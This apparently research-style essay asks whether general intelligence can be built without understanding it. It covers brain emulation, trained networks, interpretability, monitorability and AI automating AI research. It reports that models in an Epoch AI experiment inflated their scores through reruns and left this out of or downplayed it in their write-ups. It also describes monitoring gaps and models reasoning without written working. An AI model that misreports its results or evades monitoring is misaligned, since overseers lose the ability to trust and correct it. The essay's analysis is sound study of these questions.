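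Byrnes replied that the result would not be an emulation, for much the same reason that a language model trained on somebody's diary isn't one. A childhood memory that never came to mind during recording might still be stored in the person's synapses, but the network couldn't learn it. The network would also miss much of what drives a person, such as hunger, pain and hormones, because the brain handles these in deep regions that are hard to record. People who want emulations for safety hope that a copy of a trustworthy person will be trustworthy, and Byrnes thinks a network trained on part of someone's brain activity gives much weaker grounds for that hope.

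He also doubted that anyone would bother. He argued that if neural networks can reach AGI, engineers have 100,000 years of video to train them on and very little brain data, and that if neural networks can't, adding brain data won't help.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project that tried a small version of this on worms. It pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of network to predict the activity of their nerve cells. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. The networks received no information about what the worms were sensing or doing, so it is unclear how much better the predictions could get. But even if the method worked on people, the result would count as designed AGI, and the method as blind search, since engineers would be choosing a training procedure and keeping whatever came out.

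### Where the work stands

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing cells by hand on printed photographs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate a simple animal immediately. Eighteen years later, nobody has a convincing emulation of the worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl but does not yet reproduce how real worms learn or follow a smell. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm moves in a realistic zigzag.

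Part of the trouble is that the wiring diagram leaves out so much. OpenWorm's developers had electrical measurements for only some of the channels that carry currents in the worm's cells, and borrowed the rest from other species. Many of the worm's signals also bypass the wiring, as chemicals that drift from cell to cell. One group switched on nerve cells one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the diagram.

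Recording the cells of a moving worm is also difficult. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no software can yet track. The best recordings cover about half of the cells in worms held still and less than a third in worms that move freely. Schons points out that some of these problems are peculiar to worms, whose small size makes them a misleading test. That seems fair, but it explains only part of the failure, because larger animals also have chemical signals that bypass the wiring, and most models of those animals leave the signals out too.

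Researchers have made much more progress mapping brains than modelling them. In 2026 they released a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and found that most did not cover the full path from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator admitted that it had learned a single track and hardly used what it saw.

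The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The cost of mapping the rest seems to be falling fast. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse map could take 17 years and that correcting the tracing alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks that $100 million and five years might be enough. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of one woman's brain and fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that sample.

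Scanning and tracing, which need little understanding, are quickly getting cheaper. The steps that require knowing how cells behave have held researchers up, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

### When emulation might arrive

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modeling each cell's electrical state is detailed enough. Sandberg later gave a median estimate of 2064, and Hanson guessed that emulation would arrive within a century. In 2021, Byrnes thought emulation might be 100 years away, though he was very unsure, and he would not rule out brain-inspired AGI within 20 or 30 years.

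If researchers first succeed in emulating a brain of fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing model of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the range to about 2100. The Allen Institute also thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Eon is much more optimistic, and in March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. However, Eon has an incentive to sound optimistic to investors, and its fly emulation gives little reason to trust that date.

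Very few of these forecasts put a human emulation before 2045. Some industry leaders already say that AGI has arrived. They may be premature, but AI is still far ahead of emulation. Language models write programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best emulation of a worm cannot learn to avoid a bad smell. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for 20 years or more and brain research would have to go unusually well. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because people could at least measure how far away it was, and they were right about that, but the distance was long.

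### What is left of the deadline

Premise 2 is true if "understanding" means understanding intelligence. Nobody has found a step in emulation that requires a theory of planning or reasoning, and a team with enough measurements of the brain could probably succeed without one. But emulation requires far more knowledge of cells than designing AGI does, and almost certainly some knowledge of what brain regions do. It has also progressed more slowly so far, so it has not been the shortcut the premise implies.

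If Byrnes is right that people will understand the brain well enough to build AGI before they can emulate it, designers would already have an AGI design they understood well enough to build when emulation arrived, so emulation would not be much of a deadline for them. In the invented example, emulation can arrive before they have such a design.

If he is wrong and emulation can arrive without that understanding, the argument still holds, and the deadline is real, though distant. But a design that people understand by 2045 could meet that deadline and still be far too late to be the first AGI, because a company may reach AGI sooner by training a network it doesn't understand. That earlier date matters more to anyone who hopes to understand AGI before it exists.

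## Can engineers build a general intelligence they do not understand?

Alan Turing expected that engineers could build a general intelligence they did not understand. In 1950 he guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank pages.

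Turing also noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, though the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing had tried teaching a learning machine, partly with rewards and punishments. It learned a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

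According to Premise 1 of the deadline argument, people can design only what they understand well enough to build. If Turing was right, this is true of the child program but not of the educated machine.

### A circuit without a designer

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a small, well-documented case of someone building a thing without understanding it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson set out to make a chip that could tell a 1,000 Hz tone from a 10,000 Hz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

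The task would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. He used 100 cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer, so the task was a bit like timing a whole day with parts that each react within a second. Many people thought it was impossible under these constraints.

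A string of 1,800 binary digits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson's computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by combining parts of high-scoring strings and making two or three random changes to each.

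The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By about generation 4,100 the output was perfect. The run of 5,000 generations tested 250,000 circuits, a tiny fraction of the possible settings, whose number has 542 digits. It took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

He then held cells' outputs at fixed values to find out which cells mattered. He could do this to 68 of the 100 without affecting the circuit, which left 32 (some later accounts say 37). A few of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one cell whose output was not connected to anything severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but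 he did not establish which.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees to which the chip had been exposed during the run. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the same string onto a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

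Thompson explained why no engineer would have produced this circuit. Designing it on paper would have required solving equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by breaking a system into parts they can understand one at a time, and by allowing those parts to interact only in ways they can understand. These restrictions make design possible but rule out most of what the material can do, and evolution did not need them.

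A search produced Thompson's circuit, but he still had to understand how to score a bad circuit. His earlier experiments checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed. His final score rewarded very small improvements. He also had to calibrate it so that useless circuits that copied their input to their output scored nothing, because otherwise the search got stuck on them.

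The experiment refutes the general claim that people can build only things whose workings they understand, even though telling two tones apart is far from general intelligence and a circuit that fails in cool weather has little practical use.

### How people make a language model

Companies divide the work in a similar way when they make language models. *microgpt* (2026), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model. Karpathy calls it the result of a decade-long obsession with reducing these models to their essentials. The model trains on a list of 32,000 names to make up new ones, as described in Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026).

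The model does this by predicting the next letter. Karpathy's code begins with 4,192 random numbers, the weights of a small network. It picks a name, perhaps Emma, and gives the network the letters so far. The network multiplies and adds to compute a probability for each of 27 options, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the end of the name. Because the weights are random at first, the correct letter gets a probability of about 1 in 27.

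The program then measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct letter. For a probability of 1 in 27, the error is about 3.3. If the network gave the final "a" in Emma a probability of one half, the error would be about 0.7, and if it gave a probability of one, the error would be zero.

Next, the program uses calculus to work out, for each of the 4,192 numbers, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with another name. After 1,000 rounds it stops adjusting the numbers and prints 20 names it has generated.

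This search uses much more information than Thompson's. He had to make random changes and see what happened, whereas calculus shows which way to adjust every number at once, so the method still works when a network has a trillion weights. It is blind only in that nobody decides what the numbers should end up representing. Karpathy never wrote a rule about which letters tend to end a name. His code doesn't contain an alphabet, because it collects its characters from whatever file it reads. Commenters have used versions of the program to produce guitar melodies and stories written in emoji.

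To make a commercial model, developers replace the list of names with trillions of fragments of text and the 4,192 numbers with hundreds of billions or more. They then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. At every stage people write the training procedure and the scoring rule, and the adjustments produce everything else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, says that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.

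### Eight kilobytes and a terabyte

Karpathy's program is roughly 8 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, or about a hundred million times as large. At Turing's rate of a thousand binary digits a day, one person could write the program in a little over two months but would need 22 million years to write out the model. The ratio of the model's size to the program's is around two hundred times the ratio of the size of a list of the brain's connections to that of the human genome.

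The comparison leaves out the code needed to train a large model in a practical amount of time. Karpathy notes in the short program that it is the complete algorithm and that everything else is just efficiency, but efficiency matters a great deal here. If training a large model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the short program manages ten million a second, it would finish in about 300 billion years. Real training software is far longer because it has to spread the work over many thousands of chips and recover when some of them fail. But even if it came to two million lines, or about 80 megabytes, the finished model would still be 12,500 times larger. Teams can also understand software of that length by dividing it up, as they do with an airliner.

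A trained system is hard to understand even when it is small. Karpathy's network has only 4,192 weights, which at one byte each take up half as much space as the program that trained it, yet a printout of them helps explain its choices no better than a printout of a chess network's weights would. Large models are harder still to understand because there are so many more places to look.

### What the text contributes

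Much of a language model's design is in its training data, even if its program fits into 8 kilobytes. If the same program produces names when trained on one file and melodies when trained on another, then most of what the finished system can do must come from the file. Turing allowed for this in 1950, when he listed education as one of the components of an adult mind, alongside its state at birth.

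A large model's training data might contain ten trillion text fragments. At about four characters each, they come to 40 terabytes, forty times the size of the finished model. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 57,000 years to read them all.

A short training program puts almost no limit on the trained model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. That description can be no longer than the program plus the training data and any random numbers used, but these together are longer than the model itself. So a system that can write contracts and debug software need not have a simple description just because its training program is 200 lines long.

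The objection is correct, and it weakens the case that intelligence follows from a few simple principles. People gave language models their abilities by training them on human writing, not by deriving those abilities from a theory. But people also get most of their abilities from other people, and a child who grew up without language or teaching wouldn't be able to write contracts.

The objection fails to defend premise 1. Anyone can understand a given page of the training text without knowing how it changed a trillion weights. The makers of Penrose's robot could likewise know every lesson it received without knowing the algorithm it ended up with. If the text is part of the design, then the design includes 40 terabytes that no person or team has read, and developers understand even less of it than they would if the design were only the program.

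### Computing power against human knowledge

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning from rewards, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can use more computing power repeatedly overtake programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Building in that knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. Sutton's reason was that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so over a few years the methods that can use more of it have a growing advantage.

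Sutton gave examples from several fields. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how strong human players think, and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with a program that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton advised researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, which he thought were hopelessly complex, and to build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

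Yudkowsky and Soares also use Deep Blue, as their example of a fully understood system. Both uses are fair, because its programmers could understand every part without making it reason about chess as grandmasters do. So the bitter lesson is about which methods work best, and those methods can be transparent or opaque. Since Deep Blue, though, the strongest methods have been learning methods, which produce opaque systems.

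Sutton's examples show that a company with money can buy more computing power on a predictable schedule but cannot buy a theory of intelligence that way. A developer who waits for the theory is therefore likely to lose to one who doesn't. But Sutton chose the examples in hindsight, and they do not show that human ideas are useless. Karpathy's 200 lines contain several decades of those ideas, including the scheme that determines how much each earlier letter influences the network's prediction.

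On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown". They write that attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends, and that the field then progressed by finding ways to grow AIs instead. They compare the field today to alchemy, in which people could produce some striking effects without a chemistry to explain them. Sutton agrees with them about this history, though he would disagree about whether growing AIs without understanding them is a good way to proceed.

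### What researchers can read inside a trained network

Researchers have tried to understand how neural networks work for as long as they have been training them. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* recounts that in the 1980s, when a small network went wrong, researchers would sometimes print out all of its weights and study them until they found the fault. By the mid-2010s the networks were too large for that, so researchers studied single artificial neurons and found some that detected edges in pictures and others that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line of text. They have also worked out completely how certain very small networks add numbers.

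The best-known attempt on a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in 2024. The model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million "features" that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

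Researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Alongside the path through Texas, the model used a shortcut to "Austin" that skipped that step.

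They also gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only at the last moment. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Nobody could have made these discoveries about how a trained system works by reading the training code. But Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic added that the method captures only part of the computation on short, simple prompts and takes a few hours for each. At that rate, explaining the answers that a popular model gives in one minute would take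 a large staff years.

Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology. The principles of evolution are simple, but the organisms it produces are intricate, and biologists needed microscopes to see that they had cells. Similarly, people wrote a simple training algorithm and now need instruments to examine the models it produces. The comparison offers some hope that people can understand these models, since biologists have learned a great deal about organisms, but it also suggests that this could take a long time, since biology has taken centuries.

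Barez and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026 and found that the main limits remained. Current methods only partly explain many behaviours, have trouble with inputs unlike those researchers tested, and are difficult to apply to the largest models. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a stand-in for a model also cannot conclude that the original has none, because two networks can give the same answers by different means. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

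### Less to read

Many models write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer. For a while, this gave people and other models an easier way to follow what a model was doing, though the text reveals little about the weights and may leave things out.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

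One of those properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without any written working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large. A model that can solve such problems without written working leaves much less for anyone to check.

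Engineers can monitor a model without understanding how it works. Current tools for looking inside models cover only a small part of what happens there, and the models' written reasoning, which used to make up for some of this, is becoming less informative. Researchers may one day be able to trace the reasoning that models no longer write down.

### What is left of premise 1

For years, people have been building trained systems that they do not understand. These systems can write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that people must understand the finished system.

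The claim that engineers must understand a general intelligence to build it is nearly a truism if it means only that somebody has to understand the training procedure, and even then people need to understand less than one might think. Engineers know why each small adjustment to a network lowers the error on the training text. They know much less about why a network adjusted billions of times can then solve problems that were not in the text, and they usually find out what a larger model can do by training it and testing it. So people understand the parts of the procedure very well, but not all the reasons it works.

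This changes the numbers in the invented example, where people had a 30% chance of understanding a design in time and q was the chance that blind search succeeded when they did not. Emulation is unlikely before 2045 and trained networks are already very capable, so q should be high. If q is 90%, the chance that the builders understood their system, given that designed AGI came first, is 0.30/0.93, or about 32%. Learning that designed AGI came first would therefore barely change the initial 30% estimate.

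Yudkowsky's interdependent subsystems and Kosoy's theorem-proving once looked like gaps that engineers would have to understand before they could fill them, but developers got past both without the sort of theory that either writer wanted. Defenders of the strong version of premise 1 can still argue that today's models lack something, such as the ability to go on learning from experience as people do, and that engineers will have to understand the missing part before they can supply it. They may be right, but the burden of proof is now on them.

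A person can understand an algorithm completely and have no idea how powerful it is until someone runs it on enough hardware. This is the flaw in another old argument, which held that if an algorithm simple enough for one person to grasp could produce AGI, fifty years of research would already have found it. Karpathy's program combines a method of adjusting weights by calculus that became popular in 1986 with a network architecture from 2017. With only 4,192 weights, the program makes up names, and nobody watching it would guess that a vastly larger version could write software.

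In 2010, Salamon and colleagues correctly forecast that if intelligence proved less intelligible, developers would build black boxes, though developers have drawn far more on human writing than on the brain. They also expected gradual progress. Over a decade, models have improved fairly steadily as developers added data and computing power, but particular abilities can jump, as mental arithmetic did between the earlier models and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody understands the trained systems well enough to predict which ability will jump next, so gradual progress has given people less warning than the forecast implied.

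## Does the limit still hold when AI systems do the design work?

Premise 1 is about what people can design, so it limits AGI only while people design it. In the deadline argument, that period ends when emulated researchers take over. But AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and they could replace human designers decades before anyone emulates a brain.

### How much of the work AI does

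Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AI plays no part. At the second-highest, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put none of its work at the highest level, where AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution without anyone's help.

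So when Claude "leads", a person still supervises. The 26% also depends on where the raters draw the line. AI collaborated or led in over 90% of the work, and most of that work falls just below "leads", so slightly more generous raters could have reported a much higher figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from the ratings alone.

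When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it disclosed that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code went into use without human editing.

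Progress has sped up much less than the volume of code has grown. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent August to October inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these estimates.

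One reason for the gap is that people still have to read the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 hours reviewing it. Even if AI does all the writing instantly, the same work still takes 10 hours, so the engineer is at most four times as fast.

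Human understanding therefore still limits the pace, but a company can loosen that limit by letting AI do the checking too. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) working at any one time, and automatic monitors screened their actions. One monitoring system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. About 50 of the flagged records went to people, so people saw roughly one record in every one to two million by this route.

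OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, and that people still set priorities and judged results.

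### Whether AI can supply the ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, with no internet access. Each had to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training that beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

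On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%. The method also seems to have come from older methods that the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training and benefiting from lucky scores. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote in its working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

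Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the human method, but it still fell short of the original. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea even when they knew it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, based on the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles what a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics chips and access to the open web to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference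 submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their first ideas also resembled the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

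Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures. Newer models may do better, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found fast progress on the skills that AI research needs.

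It is less clear how much these failures matter. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish open-ended research from tasks that a computer can score, and agents have already beaten human experts at some scored tasks, such as tuning the training of small language models. Nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on each kind of work. If most of it comes from raising scores and adding computing power, as Sutton's bitter lesson suggests, AI could do most of the designing without much originality. If it depends on new ideas, such as the transformer architecture introduced in 2017, people still matter a great deal.

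### Checking without understanding

A designer who doesn't understand a result may still be able to check it, and mathematics shows how well this can work. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a rule never gives two nearby inputs the same output, it never gives any two inputs the same output.

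In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work by Claude Fable. It is a rule that turns three numbers x, y and z into three outputs, one of which is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. This output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2); the second, for instance, gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5. The other two outputs also match, so three different inputs give the same result. A further calculation gives −2 at every point, and any nonzero constant is enough to show that different inputs give different results when they are close enough together.

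Anyone who can do algebra can check this without knowing where the rule came from, and so can a computer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Others published checks in Lean, a similar system, on the day of the announcement.

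In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao then tried to understand the counterexample. As written, it looked to him like a "massive miracle". For the final calculation to give a constant, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, while a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Tao's explanation, which built on other mathematicians' geometric accounts, begins with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with factors A, B and C can be written as A times BC, B times AC, or C times AB, so three inputs can share an output. The construction also keeps the linear factor distinct from the other two, so a small change can't swap them, and nearby inputs never share an output. The remaining step is showing that a curved slice of this space is equivalent to ordinary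 three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Here, checking took minutes and understanding most of the rule took about a day. Understanding can take much longer, as with the matrix multiplication proof that Or Zamir found hard to follow. But mathematicians can safely use a proved result before they understand it, because the check does not depend on anyone's understanding.

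### Why nobody can check a mind the same way

A proof checker needs a formal statement to check. The Jacobian conjecture can be stated in one sentence, and mathematicians agreed on exactly what it meant long before anyone settled it, but there is no agreed formal statement of what a good or safe mind is.

To prove that an AI never deceives its users, someone must first define deception in terms of the AI's inputs and outputs. The definition has to cover misleading silence but not keeping a surprise party secret. People who agree that deception is bad still disagree about many such cases. If the definition is wrong, even a valid proof will guarantee the wrong property.

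Developers can state and prove narrower properties, such as that a chess program never makes an illegal move. Proving several of these might rule out particular accidents, but it would not guarantee that the system is safe. Even with a good definition of safety, someone would still have to find a proof about a network with a trillion weights.

It is easier to check whether a system is capable than whether it is safe. Kirgis and colleagues mention Karpathy's Autoresearch project, in which an AI repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and a computer scores each version. This process doesn't require a theory of intelligence, or even a very good idea of why an edit helped. AI can therefore improve capabilities by trial and error much more easily than safety, for which nobody has an equally good score.

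Scores can mislead too, as Epoch AI's experiment showed, and AI judges are not yet a reliable substitute. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had an AI reviewer assess their drafts over fifteen rounds, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders later did. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

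### Would a simple theory help machines more than people?

Salamon and colleagues forecast in 2010 that if intelligence is intelligible, AIs smarter than people will have a large advantage in designing better algorithms. The evidence from AI research so far points against this. Agents have been strongest at engineering and repeated experiments, which would matter most if intelligence consisted of thousands of separate pieces to collect, and weakest at the insight and judgement that would matter most if it rested on a few principles.

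The evidence from mathematics is more favourable to the forecast. When a computer can check the answer, models have found things that people had missed for decades. If part of a theory of intelligence could be stated as a precise problem, models might solve it before people did.

But people would then benefit too, because simple principles, like natural selection, are easy to pass on once someone has found them. By contrast, a machine could store and search a collection of special cases too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. So intelligibility may help machines more than people in finding a design, but it probably helps people more in understanding an existing one.

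### Whether AI could explain designs to people

AI assistants could help people understand more, as better notation did. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the counterexample and confirm some of the calculations. A model can also keep answering a confused reader's questions without becoming impatient.

Current models are not especially good at explaining their own work, though. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* notes that people had to rewrite OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős to make it clear. Both graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained about the agents' writing, even though the researchers had asked for a more accessible version. Epoch AI's models wrote detailed accounts of mechanisms that did little, but left out how they had got their scores.

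An explanation could also be clear and false. People can test an explanation by checking its predictions. If an assistant explains that a network rejects loan applicants because they have changed jobs recently, a bank can alter the job histories in a hundred applications and see whether the decisions change. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced the Texas features in Claude with California ones. Each test checks one claim, so a network with a hundred thousand mechanisms would need an enormous number of tests. AI could run them, but people would then have to trust its summary.

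The amount of reading may be manageable. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. A thousand people could read 30 billion, or about one word for every 33 weights in a trillion-weight model. But they could combine what they learned only if the network divides into parts that affect each other in a few known ways, and an AI assistant can't supply that structure if it isn't there.

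In the invented example, assistants that doubled the pace of study would bring the 100-year design forward to year 50, ten years before emulation. But if the same assistants also doubled the pace of training networks that nobody understands, those networks would still come first. People catch up only if AI speeds up explaining more than building, and companies currently spend far more on building. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work of all kinds, including explaining models.

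## What does this imply for how AGI should be designed?

The deadline argument implies that designers should assume an understandable AGI design exists and look for it, because their work will make no difference if nobody can understand any design before brain emulation arrives. Similarly, a doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has, only one of which is treatable, may as well treat that one.

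But the advice is good only if design work is useless in every other case. In the invented example with q at 90%, people understand a design in time in 30% of cases, networks that nobody understands come first in 63%, and emulation comes first in 7%. Designers who follow the advice ignore the 63%, where they might still make an opaque system safer. The 30% is probably too high, since a company could finish training a network while other people were still working out a better design. So the right strategy depends on how much people can do about a system they don't understand, and on whether they can delay it.

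### Principled and messy AGI

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years looking for a theory to build AGI from. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought safety researchers should instead work with whatever kind of AI turned out to be most capable. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described this as a dispute between "principled" AGI, which people would build from something like probability theory, and "messy" AGI, which a search process such as training would find.

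According to Taylor, both sides thought that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, that it would probably try to gain resources and deceive its operators, and that fixing its faults one at a time would only lead it to new ones. They disagreed about where to start.

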